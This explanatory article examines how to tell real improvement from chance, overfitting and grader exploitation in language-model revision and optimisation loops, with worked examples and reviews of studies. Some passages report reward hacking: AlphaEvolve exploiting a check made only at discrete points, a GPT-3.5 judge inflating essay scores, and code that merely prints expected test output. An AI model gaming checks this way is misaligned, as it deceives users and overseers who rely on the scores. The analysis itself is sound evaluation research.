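# Iterative feedback and language-model agents: telling real improvement from noise

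## The revision loop and the reasons its score can rise

A language-model agent is a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, that works on a task by taking actions and reading the results. Many agents submit an attempt, receive feedback from a source such as a test program, a measuring script, a person or a second model, and try again with that feedback in their prompt. Programmers use this revision loop to repair code, and scientists use it to fit equations to data. Some agents also revise their own instructions and tools this way, so the loop comes up in discussions of AI systems that improve themselves.

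Such a procedure is a *revision loop*, and a *round* is one attempt plus the feedback that follows it. The score usually rises over the rounds, but it can do so for several reasons, some of which would apply equally if the feedback were gibberish.

### Fitting a curve from its error

Suppose someone has measured y at five values of x. At x = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, y is 1.1, 2.9, 5.2, 6.8 and 9.1. The agent sees none of these numbers. It has to propose a formula for y, and after each proposal a script returns a single number that measures how badly the formula fits.

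That number is the mean squared error. The script squares the gap between the predicted and measured values at each point, then averages the squares. The square root of that average, the *root-mean-square error*, is easier to read because it is in the same units as y. A value of 2.5 means that predictions typically miss by about 2.5, with large misses counting extra.

The agent starts with y = x + 1 and gets back an error of 6.06. It tries a steeper line, y = 3x + 1, and gets 5.98. The two errors are almost equal, so the best slope should lie about halfway between 1 and 3. The agent submits y = 2x + 1 and the error drops to 0.022. That line is now the *incumbent*, the version the agent keeps and tries to beat. If the loop goes on long enough, the agent can add terms in x², x³ and x⁴ and adjust them until the curve passes through all five points.

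| Round | Formula | Mean squared error | Root-mean-square error | Miss at a sixth point (x = 5, y = 10.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | y = x + 1 | 6.06 | 2.46 | 4.9 |
| 2 | y = 3x + 1 | 5.98 | 2.45 | 5.1 |
| 3 | y = 2x + 1 | 0.022 | 0.15 | 0.1 |
| much later | fourth-degree curve through all five points | 0 | 0 | 5.2 |

The last column uses *held-out data*, which never influenced anything the loop did. The error on the original five points is the *selection score*, because the loop uses it to decide what to keep. The error on the sixth point is the *held-out score*. The final curve has a perfect selection score, but its held-out score is worse than that of the agent's first guess.

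Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, ran a very similar loop. They generated 50 noisy points along a line and started from five random pairs of slope and intercept. In each round they showed the model the best 20 pairs so far, with their errors, and asked for up to eight new pairs. They left the formula for the error out of the prompt because a model given the formula can often calculate the answer directly.

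A single number is the least informative feedback that is still useful for a problem like this. *Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three other kinds for tasks that an attempt either solves or fails. With pass-or-fail feedback, the agent learns only that its attempt failed. Test output also shows which test failed, the program's error message and sometimes the correct output. A written critique comes from a language model, which may be the same one that made the attempt and may or may not have seen the grading criteria. Richer feedback gives the agent more information to work with, but some of it can be exploited. For example, an agent that has seen a test's expected output can write code that only prints that output.

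### Five explanations

The agent that moved from slope 3 to slope 2 may have reasoned from the two nearly equal errors, or it may have been trying small whole numbers and reached 2 after 1 and 3. The log of scores would be the same either way. A rising score alone never shows why it rose. There are five explanations to distinguish, although all of them can apply to the same run: more attempts, keeping the best of several noisy scores, fitting the selection data, an evaluation shortcut, and real use of the feedback.

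Repetition alone can raise the score. An agent that learns nothing between tries might solve a task with probability 0.3 on each independent try. Its chance of failing five times in a row is 0.7⁵, or about 0.17, so it solves the task within five tries with probability 1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83. Over five rounds, the share of such tasks solved rises from 30% to 51%, 66%, 76% and 83%. A plot of these figures would look like a learning curve, with quick early progress and then diminishing returns.

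Real loops have this shape too. In *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (2026), the second attempt accounted for 30.5% to 58.1% of the models' total gain over ten attempts, and the first five attempts together accounted for 70.8% to 86.8%. The agent that learns nothing falls within both ranges, at 31% and 79%, so the shape of the curve is very weak evidence that a model is learning from feedback. That agent's gain is still real if the checker can be trusted, because the user ends up with a solved task, but the only feedback it uses is that the last attempt failed.

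Telling a model which of its answers are wrong can raise its score substantially on its own. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 a multiple-choice test, CommonSenseQA, and let it revise only the answers that the answer key marked wrong. Accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.7% in at most two rounds. But each question has five options, so two different random guesses among the four left after a wrong answer would include the right one half the time, which would have raised accuracy to 87.9%. When the model had to decide without the key which answers to change, accuracy fell to 38.1% after one round.

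The score can also rise through noise alone. If an agent's true accuracy stays at 50%, and it is scored on 16 fresh test items in every round, its measured score will still vary. The *standard error* of a measured score is its typical distance from the true value when the only source of error is which items were sampled. For an accuracy p measured on n items, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is √(0.25/16) = 0.125, or 12.5 percentage points. Some rounds will come out at 38% and some at 63%, with no change in the agent.

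If the loop keeps the best score and the noise is roughly normal, the score it keeps is on average 1.03 standard errors above the true value with 4 independent scores and 1.77 above it with 16. The expected best score is therefore about 63% after 4 rounds and about 72% after 16. When the winner is tested on new items, it averages 50% again. This upward bias in the winning candidate's score is called the *winner's curse*. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, derive a formula for its size when the candidates really do differ.

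A log of accepted changes is no better as evidence of improvement. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) calculate how many proposals a loop would accept if none were better than the starting version and it accepted each one that outscored the current version. On average, it would accept 2.9 of 25 such proposals and 6.5 of 1,000. The calculation assumes that the errors in the scores are independent. When every candidate is scored on the same items, the errors partly cancel and the loop accepts fewer of these proposals, so the figures are a reference point rather than a forecast for any particular system.

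Fitting the selection data is different from luck, although the two are easy to confuse in practice. A lucky candidate is no better suited to the test items than its rivals, whereas a fitted one is better on those items because the loop kept adjusting it to them, but the improvement does not carry over to others. The fourth-degree curve in the table is a pure example of fitting, and *ECG-RSI* (2026) is a less clear-cut one. This system improves a model's reading of electrocardiograms by choosing new training questions based on the model's errors on a feedback set. Over three updates, the error on the feedback set fell from 39.63% to 21.33%. The gains on external tests were 13.07 points, then 3.01, then 0.38, and in the last update results on three of the external test sets got worse. The early updates evidently taught the model something general, but by the third there was little left to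 gain outside the feedback set.

New test items expose both luck and fitting, but they are much less useful against an *evaluation shortcut*, a behaviour that a grader rewards although it does not make the work better. Suppose the task also required the curve to stay above zero everywhere, but the script checked this only at whole values of x. A curve that dips below zero between those values would pass, and would pass again on any new data checked the same way. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which describes mathematical work with Google DeepMind's search agent AlphaEvolve, reports that the system sometimes exploited this gap when the scoring program tested a condition such as positivity only at separate points.

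A language-model grader's scores can also rise without a matching improvement in the work. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 rewrite 23 college application essays over five rounds, with a second copy of GPT-3.5 as the judge. Human annotators also graded every version by the same rubric. The judge and the humans gave the original essays similar scores, but the judge's scores then climbed well above the humans'. In the last round the human scores fell while the judge's stayed high. A third copy of the model, which saw each essay without the earlier exchange, gave scores close to the humans'. So the inflation came from the judge's part in the loop, and not simply from using a model as a grader. The effect was weaker with GPT-4.

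Fresh essays would not have helped if the same judge had graded them in the same way. Chen and colleagues show algebraically that if the final grader shares a proportion λ of the loop judge's bias, the gain it measures is off on average by λ times the growth in that bias during the loop. The measured gain is therefore unbiased when λ = 0 and includes the full growth in the judge's bias when λ = 1.

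The remaining reason is that the agent used the feedback, meaning that its next attempt is better than it would have been after a message of the same form with nothing in it about this particular task. Addressing the points raised is not enough to show this. Yen and colleagues had a model annotate 842 revisions and found that 44% dealt with all of the feedback, 34% with some of it and 22% with none. Many revisions in the first group still failed, often because the agent broke a requirement that it had met before. A better attempt is not enough either, since other parts of the process can improve an answer. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026), a study of code repair by small models, lists a longer prompt, a different template, an instruction to retry and one more sample. To rule these out, a researcher has to run the loop again without the informative part of the message, because the original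 curve cannot separate their effects from those of the feedback.

### What a best-so-far curve hides

A loop *converges* when the agent keeps submitting nearly the same thing. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026), GPT-5.5 repeatedly revised the abstracts of machine-learning papers. It did most of the editing in the first few rounds and made only small changes after that. Convergence describes only how much the answer changes between rounds, so a loop can converge on a bad answer.

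A loop *oscillates* when the output or the score keeps moving back and forth. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example in which a model proposed acronyms for a long title and scored its own proposals out of 25. USTACCSF got 11, TACC-SIM got 17, TACCSF got 12 and TACC-SIMF got 17. Each fix to the pronunciation or spelling could make the acronym worse in another way.

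A loop *overfits* when the selection score rises and the held-out score does not, as in the last row of the curve-fitting table.

Many reports of revision loops plot only the *best-so-far curve*, which shows the best score reached up to each round. If the scores are s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on, the value plotted at round t is the maximum of s₁ to sₜ, so the curve never goes down. For the acronyms, it turns 11, 17, 12, 17 into 11, 17, 17, 17. This hides the oscillation, and a reader would conclude that the model reached its final answer in the second round.

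The curve also doesn't show overfitting, because it contains only selection scores and not held-out scores. In the curve-fitting loop, the best error so far falls from 6.06 to 5.98, then to 0.022 and 0, while the error at the held-out sixth point falls from 4.9 to 0.1 and then rises to 5.2.

*RSIBench-Data* (2026), a benchmark in which agents devise training data for a model, shows how much a curve of this kind can hide. In 23 settings, the agent continued after first reaching its best selection score. Its final attempt scored below that peak in 18 of them and only matched it in the other five. Keeping the best version is still sensible because it protects the final submission from the later decline. But judging the loop requires each round's own score, along with a held-out score for that round.

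### Self-Refine and what its ablations could exclude

*Self-Refine* also started much of the interest in these loops. In 2023 Madaan and colleagues had a single model write a draft, give feedback on it, and rewrite it, for up to four rounds and with no further training. They tried this on seven tasks with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4, and reported an average improvement of about 20 percentage points. The share of programs that GPT-4 sped up rose from 27.3% to 36.0%, but its mathematics score barely changed (92.9% to 93.1%). The models could not find their own errors in mathematics, where ChatGPT's feedback in 94% of cases was that everything looked good.

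The study also included ablations, which are reruns with one component removed. One version replaced the specific feedback with a generic line such as "Improve the efficiency of the code". Another removed the feedback but still let the model keep revising.

| Task | No feedback | Generic feedback | Specific feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code optimisation | 24.8 | 26.0 | 27.5 |
| Sentiment reversal | 0 | 31.2 | 43.2 |
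| Acronym generation | 48.0 | 54.0 | 56.4 |

These comparisons mainly test the first explanation, that scores rise because the model gets more attempts. If extra rounds alone produced the gains, the three columns should be about equal. They clearly differ in sentiment reversal, where the model has to turn a positive review into a negative one or the reverse. The task has 1,000 reviews, so the 12-point gap between specific and generic feedback has a standard error of only about 2 points. The code result is much weaker, because the gap between specific feedback and none is only 2.7 points, again with a standard error of about 2. For acronyms, with 250 titles, the gap between specific and generic feedback is well within the noise. The zero for sentiment reversal without feedback is hard to interpret, because the prompt may have stopped making sense without its feedback, which would make it a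 poor control.

Comparing the loop with a run without feedback only partly accounts for the gain from keeping the best of several scores. In the acronym task, the loop returned the version to which the model had given the highest total score. Those totals were part of the feedback, so a run without feedback presumably had no scores for choosing a version, and the comparison mixes the benefit of the advice with the benefit of selection. Fitting the selection data is hardly an issue, because the model wrote feedback on each item separately and there was no shared test set to adapt to.

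An evaluation shortcut is still possible because the same grader scored every column. GPT-4 graded sentiment reversal and acronyms by choosing between outputs. If it was biased toward the kind of text that specific feedback produces, the ablations would count that bias as improvement. The best evidence against this is a blind comparison elsewhere in the paper, covering 150 reviews. The researchers served as judges without knowing which version was which, and they chose the refined version 75% of the time and the direct one 21%. In a separate test, humans preferred the refined outputs to four unaided samples, which suggests that extra attempts alone don't explain the whole gain.

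Huang and colleagues found a different problem, which no ablation of the feedback could have revealed. On a *Self-Refine* task that asks for text containing 20 to 30 given concepts, the feedback prompt described the requirements more fully than the first prompt did, so the revisions partly reflected instructions that the first prompt had left out. With the original prompts, the published score rose from 44.0 to 67.0 after revision. When Huang and colleagues wrote a fuller first prompt, the model scored 81.8 before revision and 75.1 after it.

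## Minimising an unknown function from its loss values alone

In *black-box optimisation*, the agent tries to make a returned number, the *loss*, as small as possible without seeing the formula behind it. The curve-fitting example becomes this kind of problem if the agent isn't told that it is fitting a curve. Engineers face the same problem when every evaluation is a slow simulation or a laboratory experiment.

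Testing on a bare mathematical function rules out most explanations for a rising score. The same input always returns the same loss, so there is no noise to produce lucky scores. The loss is the quantity to minimise, so there is no larger test to overfit and no grader to fool. The score can still rise because the model made more attempts, used the losses, or had prior knowledge. Prior knowledge may let it guess a good point before seeing any loss, or recognise a well-known test function from a few values.

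Researchers have given language models this kind of task since 2023, when Yang and colleagues had them fit a line. In 2024 a system called LLAMBO used GPT-3.5 in a similar way to tune machine-learning settings. *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (Redko, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of the barest version, and it includes the prompts. For a function of two variables, the prompt states that the function is unknown, that smaller is better, and that x and y must lie between 0 and 1. It then gives the trial number, the best loss so far, and every earlier point with its loss. The model must return a pair of numbers it hasn't already tried. It isn't shown its earlier reasoning or told how many rounds remain.

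### A search that stops in the wrong place

Suppose the hidden loss is the smaller of two bowls. The wide bowl is 0.2 + (x − 0.3)² + (y − 0.4)², which never goes below 0.2. The narrow one is 10(x − 0.8)² + 10(y − 0.8)², which reaches 0 at (0.8, 0.8). Here are two searches that start in the middle of the square.

| Round | Greedy search | Loss | Scattered search | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 |
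| 2 | (0.4, 0.5) | 0.22 | (0.9, 0.2) | 0.60 |
| 3 | (0.3, 0.5) | 0.21 | (0.1, 0.8) | 0.40 |
| 4 | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.20 | (0.7, 0.8) | 0.10 |
| 5 | (0.2, 0.4) | 0.21 | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.30 |

The greedy search uses its feedback sensibly in every round, but it can still lose to the scattered search, which ignores the losses. Moving left lowers the loss, so the greedy search moves left again, then tries moving down. By round 4 it is at the bottom of the wide bowl, where no small step helps, and if it only ever takes small steps its best loss will stay at 0.20. The scattered search lands in the narrow bowl with only a little luck. The points with a loss below 0.2 fill about 6% of the square, so 50 random points would include at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.937⁵⁰, or about 96%.

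Redko and colleagues measured this difference in style with two numbers. *Coverage* is roughly the share of the search space that the search has reached. They computed it by drawing a circle centred on the average position of all the points tried, just large enough to include the farthest one, and dividing its area by the area of the search space. In five dimensions, the circle becomes a five-dimensional ball. *Normalised trajectory length* is the straight-line distance from the first point to the last, divided by the total distance travelled. It is 1 for a search that moves in a straight line and about 0.14 for a random walk of 50 points.

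In the example, the greedy search has a coverage of 8.5% and a trajectory length of 0.32/0.40 = 0.79, while the scattered search has a coverage of 80% and a trajectory length of 0.17. One distant point can inflate coverage, so low coverage is better evidence of a narrow search than high coverage is of a thorough one.

### Two classical optimisers

CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) samples points from a normal distribution with an adjustable centre, size and shape. It moves the centre towards the better points and stretches the distribution along directions that have lowered the loss.

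Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model, usually a *Gaussian process*, to all the losses so far. For every untried point x, the model gives a predicted loss μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x). One common rule is to try the point with the lowest μ(x) − κσ(x), where κ sets how much the uncertainty counts. A point far from all those already tried has a large σ, so the method sometimes tries it even if its predicted loss is mediocre. In the two-bowl example, this would eventually send the method to the upper right corner.

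Both methods update their parameters after new losses come in. A language model's weights stay fixed during a run, so the history can affect its next proposal only through the prompt.

### Fifty trials against CMA-ES

Redko and colleagues used 296 problems. In the first 100, called Functions, the loss is the absolute value of a random mixture of powers, sines and cosines in two variables. Each of the next 100, called Physical, has two hidden parameters of a simple system such as a spring or a pendulum, and the loss is the root-mean-square error of the predicted motion. The last 96 come from BBOB, a standard collection of test functions, and are split evenly between two and five dimensions. The prompts never identify the function or the physical system, although the BBOB prompt names the benchmark.

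Three language models (gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro) and three competitors each got 50 trials on each problem. The first competitor was plain CMA-ES, and the second was Centaur, a hybrid in which the language model can override a CMA-ES proposal and CMA-ES learns from the result. The third was a *Monte Carlo tree search*, which arranges earlier points in a tree, picks a branch that is either promising or neglected, and shows the language model only the path to it. The table gives averages over the three models, with the plain language model's wins first.

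| Problems | Against CMA-ES | Against Centaur | Against tree search | Coverage, model / CMA-ES | Trajectory length, model / CMA-ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions | 82–18 | 81–19 | 87–13 | 35% / 45% | 0.62 / 0.16 |
| Physical | 40–60 | 33–67 | 54–46 | 22% / 71% | 0.68 / 0.17 |
| BBOB, two dimensions | 26–22 | 23–25 | 29–19 | 26% / 37% | 0.66 / 0.18 |
| BBOB, five dimensions | 13–35 | 10–38 | 25–23 | 20% / 41% | 0.53 / 0.11 |

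The language models moved in fairly straight lines through a small part of the space, like the greedy search in the example. On the Functions problems, this was enough to win easily. Redko and colleagues attribute this to the many local minima, since a downhill search will soon find a good one. How they built the loss probably helps too. If a smooth function takes both positive and negative values, its absolute value is zero along a whole curve, so there are many perfect answers.

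All three models lost to CMA-ES on the Physical problems, which have isolated optima, and they lost badly in five dimensions. If two methods were equally good, the number of wins in 48 problems would typically fall within about 3.5 of 24, so 26–22 is a tie and 13–35 is not. The CMA-ES figures are identical for every model, so the same CMA-ES runs were evidently reused and the three comparisons aren't independent. Win counts also don't measure how large the differences in loss were.

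More trials did not help the language models catch up in five dimensions. DeepSeek-V3.2's record against CMA-ES went from 12–36 after 50 trials to 8–40 after 75 and 5–43 after 100. Its coverage rose from 17% to 26% over that range, while CMA-ES's rose from 41% to 66%.

Wide coverage does not guarantee good results. The tree search covered 79% to 96% of the space on average but beat the plain models on none of the four sets, because it used its trials to explore and rarely followed up a good region. Redko and colleagues attribute this partly to the settings they chose. Some runs were also greedier than others. On the Functions problems, DeepSeek-V4-Pro covered 71% of the space, well above CMA-ES, and had the best record of the three models, at 89–11.

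In a separate test of single decisions, the researchers evaluated ten random points in the square, gave a model the list, and asked for five more. The next proposal was always close to the best of the ten, not to the most recent. When they added one line to the prompt telling the model to work like Bayesian optimisation, the proposals stayed close to the best point, and the reasoning of all three models still described small steps along an estimated gradient.

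A model that stays near the best point is still using the losses, since it has to find that point in the list. This is a very limited use of feedback, because the prompt already contains the best loss and the model only has to look up the matching point. The one-line instruction is also a weak test of whether a model could carry out Bayesian optimisation. The method needs a fitted statistical model, and the language models had no tool to fit one. They also didn't know how many rounds remained, which made it hard to judge how many to use for exploring.

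### Refinement, drift and plateaus

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, found that staying close to good solutions separates good language-model optimisers from bad ones, although it looks like a weakness in the earlier results. They studied evolutionary search, in which the loop keeps a pool of candidates, picks parents from the best 20%, and has a language model write new versions of them. They tested fifteen models on eight tasks, including route planning, prompt writing and rules for packing bins. Each run lasted 30 generations of ten candidates, and they ran each model on each task twice.

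The successful models often produced candidates slightly better than their parents, and their candidates gradually gathered in one region. The weaker models drifted, producing very different candidates that were rarely better. Novelty by itself did not predict the final result. In a regression, larger edits were associated with worse results (standardised coefficient −0.33), but that effect fell to nearly zero (−0.02) once the analysis included how often a model's candidates improved on their parents (0.53).

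Some of this is close to circular, since a search that improves on its parents more often tends to end up higher. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which the researchers replaced a share of the candidates with ones from a model that had similar unaided ability but refined less reliably. As that share grew, results got steadily worse on route planning and bin packing, while the effect on prompt writing was weaker and less consistent. Zhang and colleagues point out that swapping the model changes more than how reliably it refines candidates. The models were also from the generation of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5.

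The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they tested different settings. Zhang and colleagues compared language models with one another inside a loop that also kept a pool of alternatives. The models knew what the task was, and they commonly failed by wandering too far. Redko and colleagues compared a lone model with CMA-ES on functions it knew nothing about, and the model commonly failed by settling too early.

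A greedy search that starts in a good place should improve quickly and then stall. *SemanticOpt* (Meindl, Tian and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern on practical problems that come with a description, such as mixing paints to match a colour or shaping an aerofoil. The score is 0 at the median value from random sampling and 1 at the true optimum. After 25 evaluations, the language model Qwen 3.5 27B averaged 0.822 over nine benchmarks, below the 0.872 of a strong Bayesian optimiser. After fine-tuning on more than 100,000 recorded runs of Bayesian optimisation, the same model averaged 0.904. Its score on the aerofoil problem rose from 0.462 to 0.797.

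GPT-5.4 stalled while there was still more to gain from its starting points. Meindl and colleagues showed this by taking benchmarks on which GPT-5.4 had beaten their fine-tuned model and giving their model GPT-5.4's first five points. Their model sometimes fell behind at first but was ahead after 25 evaluations. The benefit of fine-tuning also suggests that the untuned models' plateau comes from how they were trained and not from the format of the task.

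### Whether the losses matter

Even beating CMA-ES doesn't prove that a model uses the losses. A more direct test is to compare the model with random search at the same budget. Redko and colleagues did not make this comparison, but *A Closer Look at Agentic BBO* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) did, using DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on BBOB functions. Every method got the same starting points and number of evaluations. Higher scores are better.

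| Method | Score on BBOB functions |
|---|---|
| Random search | 0.216 |
| Language model proposing points directly from the history | 0.460 |
| CMA-ES | 0.484 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 0.497 |
| TuRBO, a Bayesian optimiser that searches locally | 0.592 |
| The same language model as an agent that can write and run code | 0.661 |

The direct proposals clearly beat random search and came close to CMA-ES. When the model could use code to analyse the same kind of history (last row), it beat every classical method in the comparison, so the losses contained a lot of information that it had missed when it only read them.

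Beating random search is still not conclusive, because a model can do so by guessing well. The popular test functions Ackley and Rastrigin have their optimum at the exact centre of the usual search space, so a model that tries the centre first gets a perfect score without using any feedback. To deal with this, Hu, Chennakesavalu and Graff (2026) disguised five well-known functions in *Frontier LLMs are effective batch optimizers*. They shuffled and flipped the axes, stretched each one unevenly, and rescaled the losses. Each method got 120 evaluations, and the table shows how far its best point was from the optimum, averaged over five runs with one proposal per round.

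| Disguised function | Random search | Bayesian optimisation | Claude Opus 5, history only | Claude Opus 5, whole conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branin (2 dimensions) | 0.45 | 0.0012 | 0.19 | 0.000001 |
| Hartmann-3 (3) | 0.28 | 0.0004 | 0.73 | 0.000001 |
| Hartmann-6 (6) | 1.27 | 0.075 | 0.91 | 0.024 |
| Ackley (5) | 18.6 | 3.5 | 16.0 | 0.35 |
| Rastrigin (5) | 39.4 | 20.3 | 23.9 | 8.4 |

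In the last column, the model worked in a single conversation, so it could look back at its earlier reasoning. It did better than Bayesian optimisation on all five functions, although with five runs the difference on Hartmann-6 is within the noise. When it saw only the list of points and losses, it did much worse, and on Hartmann-3 its average was worse than random search's. Redko and colleagues used this history-only format, though with different models, so some of the weakness they found may come from the prompt and not from the models.

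The stretching moves the optimum of Ackley and Rastrigin but keeps it within the middle half of each axis, so a preference for central points would still help. Hu and colleagues also found that the models sometimes recognised a disguised function from the pattern of its values. But that recognition requires reading the losses, and blind guessing would not regularly land within a millionth of the optimum. This is strong evidence that the losses matter for a recent model with its whole conversation available.

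Another way to test this is to shuffle the losses among the points already tried. A model that uses the losses should then do worse, or at least propose something different. This is a form of placebo feedback, because the numbers are still there but no longer match their points. Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, tried it on a search for genes that produce a given effect when switched off. Over five rounds of 128 genes in one dataset, Claude 3.5 Sonnet found an average of 59.4 relevant genes with true results and 57.6 with shuffled ones. In another dataset, the averages were 78.8 and 79.4. Two smaller models didn't do consistently worse with shuffled results either. The models saw the names of the genes, so they could have relied mostly on their knowledge of biology.

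A newer model did respond to the scores of its earlier choices. In *Prior or Feedback?* (Chan and Mora Jimenez, 2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose training settings for a neural network that predicts the behaviour of physical equations. It beat random search in all 36 runs, but its first choice, made before any feedback, was typically already better than 91.7% of random ones. Chan and Mora Jimenez then returned to points in 18 recorded runs, reassigned the scores among the settings already tried, and asked the model for its next choice again. The choice shifted in all 18 runs, typically by about as much as changing one of the twelve settings outright. Rewriting the scores in scientific notation had no such effect, so a change in format does not explain the shift.

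These two results are compatible because Gupta and colleagues measured the final outcome, while Chan and Mora Jimenez measured only the next choice. A model could react to every score without reaching a better final outcome. *FGSS-BO* (2026) comes closer to testing both, but it shuffled the outcomes in only one part of a larger system, and the statistical model that helped choose candidates kept the true history. The effect of shuffling on the final result was too small to tell from zero.

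None of these three experiments used a bare function. A simple test on one would be to shuffle the losses in the list before every round, run the whole search, and compare the best true loss with that of an unaltered run. With shuffled losses, a greedy model should cluster its proposals around whichever point was assigned the lowest loss.

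## Fitting equations and simulators to data from reported error

Scientists fitting an equation or a simulator to measurements usually have some theory about what they are measuring. A language-model agent can propose an equation or simulator settings, get the misfit from a script, and revise. Unlike an agent searching a function with no scientific context, it can also draw on whatever its training data contained about the subject. Its first answer may already fit well, so a good final fit doesn't show that the later rounds helped.

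Much of the fitting also happens within a single round. In a typical equation-discovery system, the language model writes only the form of the equation, such as y = a + b sin(cx). A numerical optimiser then finds the values of a, b and c that minimise the mean squared error. A model that guesses the right form on the first try gets a near-perfect score without any feedback.

### Three rounds of material models

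Tacke, Busch and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Driven Design of Physics-Constrained Constitutive Models*, studied a loop that writes *constitutive models*, which predict the stress in a material from its deformation. One agent, the Creator, writes code for a small neural network with some physics built in, and training sets the network's weights. A second agent, the Inspector, checks the code against nine physical requirements and sends it back if it finds a violation. After the Inspector approves a model, the Creator gets a table of the model's predictions on the training data, with error measures, and tries to improve the model. The Creator does this twice, so each run produces three approved models and returns the most accurate.

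The researchers used four datasets, two language models (Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.5) and three arrangements: the Creator alone, the Creator with an Inspector, and the Creator with an Inspector that could run numerical checks. They ran each of the six combinations of language model and arrangement ten times on each dataset, so pooling them gives 60 models per round for each dataset. They measured accuracy by R², which is 1 for a perfect fit, 0 for always predicting the average, and negative for anything worse.

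| Dataset | Mean accuracy over the three rounds | Spread between models |
|---|---|---|
| Rubber, measured | No discernible trend | Large |
| Rubber, synthetic | No discernible trend | Large |
| Human brain tissue | Small gain in round 2, none in round 3 | Much smaller than for rubber |
| Pig skin | Rises in every round | Falls slightly |

Tacke and colleagues attribute this to how much room the first model leaves for improvement. On rubber, the agents soon have a near-perfect model, so they use the remaining rounds to try unconventional ideas, and the scores vary widely. On skin, the hardest dataset, they improve the model steadily over the rounds. The paper's evidence of exploration on rubber is that individual rounds vary a lot while the final models hardly vary.

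Chance alone would produce that contrast, without any exploration or response to feedback. Suppose each proposal has an 80% chance of an R² of 1 and a 20% chance of an R² of 0, regardless of earlier rounds. The R² in each round then has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4, with no trend. A run that keeps the best of its three models ends with an R² of 0 only if all three models have an R² of 0, which happens 0.8% of the time. The R² of the final models therefore has a mean of 0.99 and a standard deviation of 0.09.

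If exploration after an early success explains the rubber results, the scores should vary more in rounds 2 and 3 than in round 1, and poor models should follow good ones more often than they follow other poor ones. We would not expect either pattern from chance alone. Tacke and colleagues discuss neither comparison, so their explanation is possible but unsupported.

The rising mean on skin is also weaker evidence than it looks. If the rounds made no difference, three means would come out in rising order one time in six, and this would happen on at least one of four datasets 52% of the time. This calculation ignores the size of the rise. With 60 models per round, a large rise could still be convincing, but the paper reports no significance test, such as a comparison of the first and third models within each run. Even a real rise might come from repairing a few broken first models, since some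 of the skin runs in which Kimi worked without an Inspector produced very poor fits.

The rubber results do not show that refinement is useless either, because a modest improvement could easily go unnoticed. With a standard deviation of 0.4, the mean of 60 models has a standard error of about 0.05, and the difference between two independent means has a standard error of about 0.07. The plateau on brain tissue may have a different cause. The best Opus model had an R² of only 0.45 for stretching, against 0.96 for the best expert-designed model, but the experts used a set of variables that the agents' instructions ruled out. More rounds under the same instructions were unlikely to close that gap.

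The Inspector's criticisms clearly changed what the Creator wrote, though not always for the better. With full instructions, adding the Inspector raised the share of models that passed separate numerical checks of the physics from 90% to 95% for Opus and from 47% to 60% for Kimi. These gains are about 1.5 and 2 standard errors, even if all 120 models in each set-up count as independent. In a repeat of the experiment on synthetic rubber, the prompts named the nine requirements but didn't explain them. Opus passed 83% of the time alone, but none of its 30 models passed with the Inspector. The Inspector raised mistaken objections, and in nearly every round the Creator responded by adding a term for changes in volume, which broke a symmetry the material should have. When the Inspector could run the numerical checks itself, 90% passed.

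### Finding a simulator's settings

Simulators often contain settings that nobody can measure directly. *Calibration* means adjusting them until the output matches known data. In *Agentic Calibration of Grey-Box Simulation Models*, Gómez-Guillén, Díaz and colleagues (2026) had a language model, Qwen3.6 27B, calibrate a simulator of anal cancer with ten unknown settings. Each setting is the yearly probability that a precancerous lesion disappears in one age group, so lower values leave more lesions that can turn into cancer. The language model received a description of the simulator, a summary of its source code and, after every attempt, the signed error in each of eight age groups.

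| Attempt | Probabilities tried | Simulated cancer rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting guess | 0.40 | 23–24% too low |
| First proposal | 0.25 | 10–20% too high |
| Second proposal | 0.28 to 0.33 | Between 7.5% too low and 3.7% too high |
| Last proposal | 0.280 to 0.321 | Within 0.5% |

The model can infer from medical knowledge that a lower probability means more cancer, but not how much to change the settings of this particular simulator. A straight line between the first two attempts puts the right value at about 0.31, and the second proposal averaged 0.30. The squared error then fell from 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ to 4.9 × 10⁻¹¹ as the model corrected individual age groups. Prior knowledge alone probably couldn't produce a fit this close, so the rounds evidently mattered.

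The comparison with other optimisers is less clear. Over ten runs, the agent's median squared error was about 27 times lower than that of BAxUS, a Bayesian optimiser designed for problems with many settings, and the agent used 16 evaluations to BAxUS's 110. Taking the square root, the typical error was only about five times smaller (√27 ≈ 5.2), or roughly 0.2% of the cancer rate instead of 1%. When the researchers required that the probabilities never rise with age, the two methods ended with similar errors.

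BAxUS also received much less information from each evaluation. It received one total error, while the agent received eight signed errors, so the agent had 128 numbers from 16 evaluations and BAxUS had 110 numbers from 110 evaluations. A comparison with a classical least-squares method, which also uses the separate errors, would be fairer. The experiment shows that the agent needed fewer simulations, which is valuable when each one is slow, but it doesn't show that the agent made better use of the same feedback.

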